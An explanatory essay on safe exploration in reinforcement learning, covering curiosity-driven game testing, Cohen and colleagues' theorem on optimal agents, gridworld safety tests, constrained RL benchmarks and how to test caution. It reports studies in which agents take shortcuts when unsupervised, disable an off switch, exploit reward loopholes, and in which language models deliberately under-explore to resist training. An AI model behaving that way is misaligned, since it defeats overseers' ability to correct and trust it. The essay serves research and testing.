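A curious agent may leave a permitted area because everything inside it has become familiar. Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used this tendency to find faults in a video game. They trained 320 agents at the game company Electronic Arts on a map measuring 500 by 500 metres, with walls to climb, elevators and sequences of jumps. A location counted as new if it was more than 5 metres from every location the agents had already visited. The only reward was a count bonus:

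r = 0.5 × (1 − N/500)

where N is the number of visits to that location by all agents together. A location with 400 visits gives 0.1, while a new one gives almost 0.5.

The agents covered about 90% of the map in around 24 hours and found several ways out of it. One was through a piece of wall that Gordillo and colleagues had deliberately made passable. Agents also got out in an unintended way, by getting stuck between two objects until the game's physics engine threw them into the air and off the map. The designers had also meant to close off two regions inside the map, but the agents found a way into only one of them.

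This is a success for game testers, but the same bonus would be a hazard in a factory because it depends only on how often agents have visited a place, not on whether they are allowed there. A closed area keeps its full bonus while the bonuses for open areas run out, so it eventually becomes the most attractive place to go. A noisy television causes a similar problem because watching it earns a bonus without being useful.

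Gordillo and colleagues ended an episode whenever an agent crossed the map's outer boundary, but agents still found ways across. A designer could instead remove the bonus for forbidden areas or add a penalty. Either measure works only for areas the designer has thought to mark, and this map's designers had not noticed some of its faults.

Random agents that restarted from the same kinds of places as curious agents reached only the easily accessible parts of the map. A barrier that stops random agents may therefore fail to stop curious ones, so testers can't use an agent that explores poorly to check barriers meant for one that explores well.

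### False beliefs that the agent never corrects

Too little exploration can be dangerous when the neglected action is the one that reveals a hazard. Suppose a warehouse robot reaches a blind corner and can either drive on at full speed or stop for two seconds to look. If someone is behind the corner 1% of the time, there is a 61% chance that the robot meets nobody in its first 50 passes. Full speed then looks better because it saves time and has caused no collisions. A robot that never stops to look can learn how often people stand there only from collisions.

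Bad experiences early in training can also make an agent overestimate risk and become too cautious. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) describes this problem in a small grid world called island navigation, where the agent must cross an island without entering the water. The agent assigns low values to safe states, avoids them, and so never collects the experience that would correct those values. A DQN agent learned to separate risky states from safe ones and found the best policy when it also received information about how safe each state was.

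An agent that stops exploring is also vulnerable to changes like the unannounced rule changes in AdaExploreBench. If a busy workplace moves behind the warehouse's blind corner, a robot with years of good experience is in more danger than a new one, because it has more evidence that full speed is safe.

### Why an agent that tries everything ends badly

The usual remedy for false beliefs is to keep trying everything now and then. Much of reinforcement learning theory makes this harmless by assuming that the environment is ergodic, meaning the agent can always get from any state to any other. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines what happens without that assumption.

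Their theorem concerns agents that are guaranteed to become optimal eventually. Let h be everything that has happened to the agent so far, V\*(h) the best expected return from that point, and V^π(h) the expected return of the agent's own policy π. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if

V\*(h) − V^π(h) → 0 with probability 1

in every computable environment. Roughly, this means every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate, including ones with hidden information, changing rules and no resets. The guarantee demands less than low regret does, because it compares the agent only with what is still possible from its current position. An agent in a trap where every action earns nothing meets the condition perfectly.

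The theorem also assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning no way to get nearly the maximum reward for practically all of the future. Under these conditions, Cohen and colleagues prove that for any event, the agent will either cause it or permanently lose the ability to do so. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their term, incapacitated.

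The proof works roughly as follows:

1. Suppose the agent jumps off a cliff ten times, survives, and never jumps again.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the real one, except that the eleventh jump leads to maximum reward forever. A program can describe this environment, so the agent must become optimal there as well.
3. Nothing the agent has seen distinguishes the two environments. If it refuses to jump in the real one, it also refuses in the second one and forgoes the maximum reward forever. This contradicts the guarantee, so the agent must jump again.
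4. The same argument applies after any number of jumps and to any other plan. The agent therefore tries every plan infinitely often in every situation that keeps recurring.
5. If a plan destroys the agent with probability of at least δ each time, its chance of surviving k attempts is at most (1 − δ)^k. For δ = 0.1%, this is 37% after 1,000 attempts and 0.005% after 10,000.

The agent can escape destruction only if the opportunities for it stop recurring. "Incapacitated" is a strong word for an agent without such opportunities, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't fit a chess program, which never had a way to destroy itself. But they argue that an agent acting in the real world would have to lose many of its abilities before it could no longer harm itself.

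They also prove a slightly weaker result for agents that become optimal only on average over time, such as a Thompson sampling agent for general environments. The theorems do not cover ordinary ε-greedy agents, which aren't guaranteed to become optimal in such a wide range of environments. The theorems also give no timescale, so the destruction could come long after people stop using the agent.

### Prior knowledge, weaker goals and mentors

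With prior knowledge, step 2 of the proof fails and the theorem no longer applies. If the designer builds in the knowledge that jumping off a cliff never leads to lasting reward, the agent can rule out the second environment and has no reason to keep jumping. The knowledge must be correct. Ergodicity is also a form of prior knowledge, and an agent that wrongly assumes it will treat a trap as recoverable. Cohen and colleagues compare the alternative to raising children, where parents try to keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic so that the child can break an arm but not a neck while learning what to avoid.

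Another option is to give up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues describe a Bayesian agent with two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until an unknown moment and 1 at every step after it. The agent starts with a 50% belief that this moment will never come and a 25% belief that the second action gives 1 from the beginning. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the first step raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.59, on a scale where 1 means the maximum reward forever. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that the action will never give a reward. Another try would then have an expected value of at most 0.46, so the agent stops exploring. It has about a 1% chance of being wrong and missing half of the possible reward forever, but it no longer has to try everything.

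An agent can also leave exploration to a mentor, such as a person. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that acts on its own to exploit and hands control to the mentor to explore. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. They proved that the probability of handing over control goes to zero over time, and that Mentee's expected return eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's.

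The experiment used a 10 × 10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It also earned more than its mentor, while handing control to the mentor in only about 7% of steps.

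Mentee's guarantee covers only exploration. The agent can still enter a trap while exploiting if it generalises badly from what it has seen. The approach also depends on the mentor avoiding traps, so a mentor who doesn't know about a danger could lead the agent into it.

### AI Safety Gridworlds

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, an early attempt to turn such dangers into tests, Leike and colleagues built environments on grids of at most 10 × 10 cells. Each environment has a reward, from which the agent learns, and a hidden performance score, which measures whether the agent did what its designers wanted. The two are identical in some environments, where the difficulty lies in earning the reward, and differ in others, where the reward leaves out something the designers care about.

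In the side-effects environment, for example, a box stands between the agent and its goal. The quickest route is to push the box into a corner, but nobody can move it out again. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports that this route gives a visible return of 45 and a hidden score of 35, while a route two steps longer gives 43 on both. An agent that learns from visible reward alone therefore learns the damaging route.

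Leike and colleagues tested Rainbow and A2C, an actor-critic algorithm, training each for a million steps:

| Environment | Difficulty | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | The short route pushes a box into a corner | Both ignored whether they could move the box back |
| Absent supervisor | A shortcut brings a penalty only when a supervisor is present | Both took the shortcut when the supervisor was absent |
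| Off switch | A tile stops the agent in half of all episodes, and a button disables the tile | A2C learned to press the button and Rainbow did not |
| Boat race | Going back and forth over one arrow pays as much as a full lap | Both went back and forth |
| Tomato watering | A bucket over the agent's head makes all plants look watered | Both used the bucket |
| Island navigation | Entering the water breaks the robot | Both learned the route but entered the water more than 100 times on the way |
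| Lava world | The bridge over the lava moves by one cell after training | Average returns fell to −72.5 for Rainbow and −78.5 for A2C |

Island navigation tests safe exploration directly. The agents received their distance to the nearest water at every step, which was enough information to avoid it, but neither algorithm had a way to use that distance as a constraint. The agents' final policies looked fine, and only the training record showed that they had entered the water while learning.

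In the boat race and the tomato environment, better exploration would probably make things worse, because the agent's reward has a loophole and an agent that searches more thoroughly finds it sooner. A tester who sees only the visible reward would count finding it as successful exploration.

These agents are old, and Leike and colleagues did not expect them to do well on hidden scores, because nobody had designed them for the task. The researchers also discarded the worst 25% of runs to reduce variance, which is questionable in a safety test because the worst runs may matter most.

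More recent studies have used the same grids. One agent in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) averaged a return of 46.0 in island navigation but −34.1 in the distributional-shift environment (the lava world). Good performance with one hazard is therefore weak evidence that an agent will perform well with another.

### Putting a limit on harm

A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds a cost to the ordinary model, alongside the reward. The agent must find the policy π that solves

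maximise E[Σ γᵗ r_t] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c_t] ≤ d

where r_t is the reward at step t, c_t is the cost, and d is the highest expected total cost the designer accepts. The cost might be 1 for every step a robot spends in a hazard zone and 0 otherwise.

Many algorithms solve this with a Lagrange multiplier, λ. The agent maximises return − λ × cost, and the algorithm raises λ as long as the cost is above the limit. Suppose the limit is 25, and one route has a return of 30 and a cost of 60, while another has a return of 20 and a cost of 10. The agent starts with the first route because λ is low, and the second becomes better once λ passes 0.2. But the agent has to drive through the hazards for some time before λ is high enough, so the method restricts the final policy more reliably than it restricts exploration.

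The limit also applies to an average over episodes. With d = 25 and no discounting, a robot meets the limit if it spends 25 steps in hazard zones in every episode, or 250 steps in one episode out of ten and none in the others. Averaging is reasonable for wear and tear, but not for collisions with people. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) therefore argues that safety-critical tasks need a limit of zero.

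### Results on Safety-Gymnasium

Safety-Gymnasium is a widely used set of CMDP environments in which simulated robots move among hazards or obey speed limits. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) describes it as an upgrade of Safety Gym, an earlier set of environments from OpenAI.

Wagner and colleagues tested 11 algorithms on seven of its tasks with a cost limit of zero and five runs each. Their own algorithm, SB-TRPO, requires every update to achieve a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction available, and uses the remaining freedom to increase reward. An older algorithm, CPO, ignores reward and only reduces cost whenever the policy is over the limit. The table shows selected results for Point Goal, where a simple robot has to reach goals among hazards:

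| Algorithm | Average return | Average cost | Episodes without any violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |
| C-TRPO | −2.5 | 8.7 | 88% |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 34% |
| CUP | 7.2 | 110 | 15% |

The two algorithms with the fewest violations had negative returns, so they were safe but not useful. SB-TRPO made some progress on the task, but about a third of its episodes still contained a violation. Yet its average cost of 18 would count as safe under the limit of 25 that researchers often use in Safety-Gymnasium. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the older algorithms, since most of them were designed for cost limits above zero.

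Wagner and colleagues also report a "safe reward", which averages the returns but counts every episode with a violation as 0. This prevents positive returns in unsafe episodes from raising an algorithm's score. But if an algorithm's returns are negative, a violation raises its score, because 0 is better than −1.5. The safe reward therefore has to be read alongside the other columns.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, reports similar results with more training. It has eight tasks inspired by Safety-Gymnasium, each with three levels of difficulty, and trains every algorithm for 500 million steps with a cost limit of 25. Ordinary PPO, which ignores costs, stayed within the limit in only three of the 24 task-level combinations. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier stayed within it in 23, but had the highest reward among safe policies in only two. Another algorithm,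 P3O, had the highest safe reward in eight but broke the limit in seven. No algorithm was best throughout, so the choice depends on how much reward a user will give up for fewer violations.

Most of these figures describe the policy at the end of training. Wagner and colleagues say that safe exploration during training is beyond their scope and assume that training happens in a simulator or another controlled setting. Similarly, *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports costs close to zero once training settles, on tasks that include eight speed-limit environments from Safety-Gymnasium. That is a good result for the finished agent, but someone training on a real robot needs to know the total cost from the first step.

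A safety filter overrides actions that it classifies as unsafe during training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) claims that an agent trained with a suitable filter eventually performs as well as one trained directly under hard constraints. If so, safety during exploration need not reduce the final reward. The difficulty is building a filter that can recognise unsafe actions before the agent has tried them. Wagner and colleagues note that such methods typically require an accurate model of the environment.

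### Telling caution from inability

An agent that never leaves its starting position never falls off a cliff. To find out whether a clean record reflects caution or inability, a tester can use two versions of the same task. In one, the cliff is real. In the other, the layout is the same, but the drop is only painted on the floor, and the agent can see the difference. The following table shows four invented agents with 30 runs in each version:

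| Agent | Reached the goal, painted drop | Reached the goal, real drop | Fell off the real drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 29 | 28 | 0 |
| Overcautious | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| Unable | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Reckless | 29 | 18 | 12 |

Three of the four agents never fell, so counting falls alone can't distinguish them. The painted version shows that the overcautious agent can walk the route and the unable agent can't. The reckless and careful agents look equally good in the painted version, so telling them apart requires a real drop.

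The results are harder to interpret if the tester trains a separate agent in each version. When a fall ends the episode, an agent gets less practice on the second half of the route, and it may fail there because it has never learned the way. The tester can check for this with a third version that gives the same penalty for a fall but puts the agent back on the path. If an agent trained in that version learns the route, lack of practice was probably the problem.

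The absent-supervisor environment is also a matched pair, because only the supervisor's presence changes. The agents took the long way when supervised, so inability cannot explain why they took the shortcut when unsupervised.

In *CRAX*, ordinary PPO is the baseline for what an agent can achieve when it ignores safety costs. In one episode of a navigation task, PPO drove straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals, while a constrained algorithm called CRPO drove around most of them and still reached 31. When the agents had to learn from camera images, no algorithm, including PPO, learned a meaningful policy in five of the eight tasks, so a low safety cost in those tasks would not be evidence of caution.

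Poor tuning can also make an algorithm look cautious. In a task where the robot pushes a block, Tomilin and colleagues changed one general PPO setting unrelated to safety, and the rewards of three constrained algorithms rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81. Much of the reward these algorithms had seemed to sacrifice for safety had been lost to poor tuning.

### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose an agent completes 300 independent trials without a failure. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% would do this about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so at 95% confidence the tester can rule out only failure rates above about 1%. At that rate, an agent would fail about 100 times in 10,000 deliveries. To rule out rates above 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure.

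The trials must also be independent. Running 300 episodes with one trained agent tests the training method only once. If one training run in ten produces a reckless agent, a tester who examines a single run has a 90% chance of missing the problem, no matter how many episodes the test includes.

Running more trials doesn't reveal a hazard that the test leaves out. The agents in the lava world trained for a million steps, but when the bridge was moved by one cell, they ran into the lava or kept bumping into a wall. In a CMDP, the measured cost includes only the hazards that someone has put into the cost function. A robot that avoids every marked zone but knocks over an unmarked shelf has a cost of zero. Leike and colleagues wrote that a test suite like theirs can "only point out the presence of a problem, not prove its absence".

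Curious agents can help find missing hazards, as they did in the video game. A tester can run them in a simulator and add a test for every unexpected way out they discover. But the simulator has to contain the fault. If it models a loose fence as solid, exploring it won't reveal that a real robot can push through.

An agent may also explore differently in training, in tests and in use. In most of the gridworlds, Rainbow's share of random actions fell from 100% to 1% during training. At the cliff, the robot never falls if a tester switches exploration off, but it falls in 5% of walks with ε = 0.01 and 40% with ε = 0.1. If the agent will keep learning after deployment, the test should leave learning and exploration on, with the same settings as in deployment. For a language-model agent, those settings include the temperature and the harness.

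Even with identical settings, the agent's behaviour may depend on signs that it is being tested, as it depended on the supervisor in the gridworld. A language model can also under-explore on purpose during training to influence what it learns, as Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking*, although the models that resisted training in this way were built for the study.
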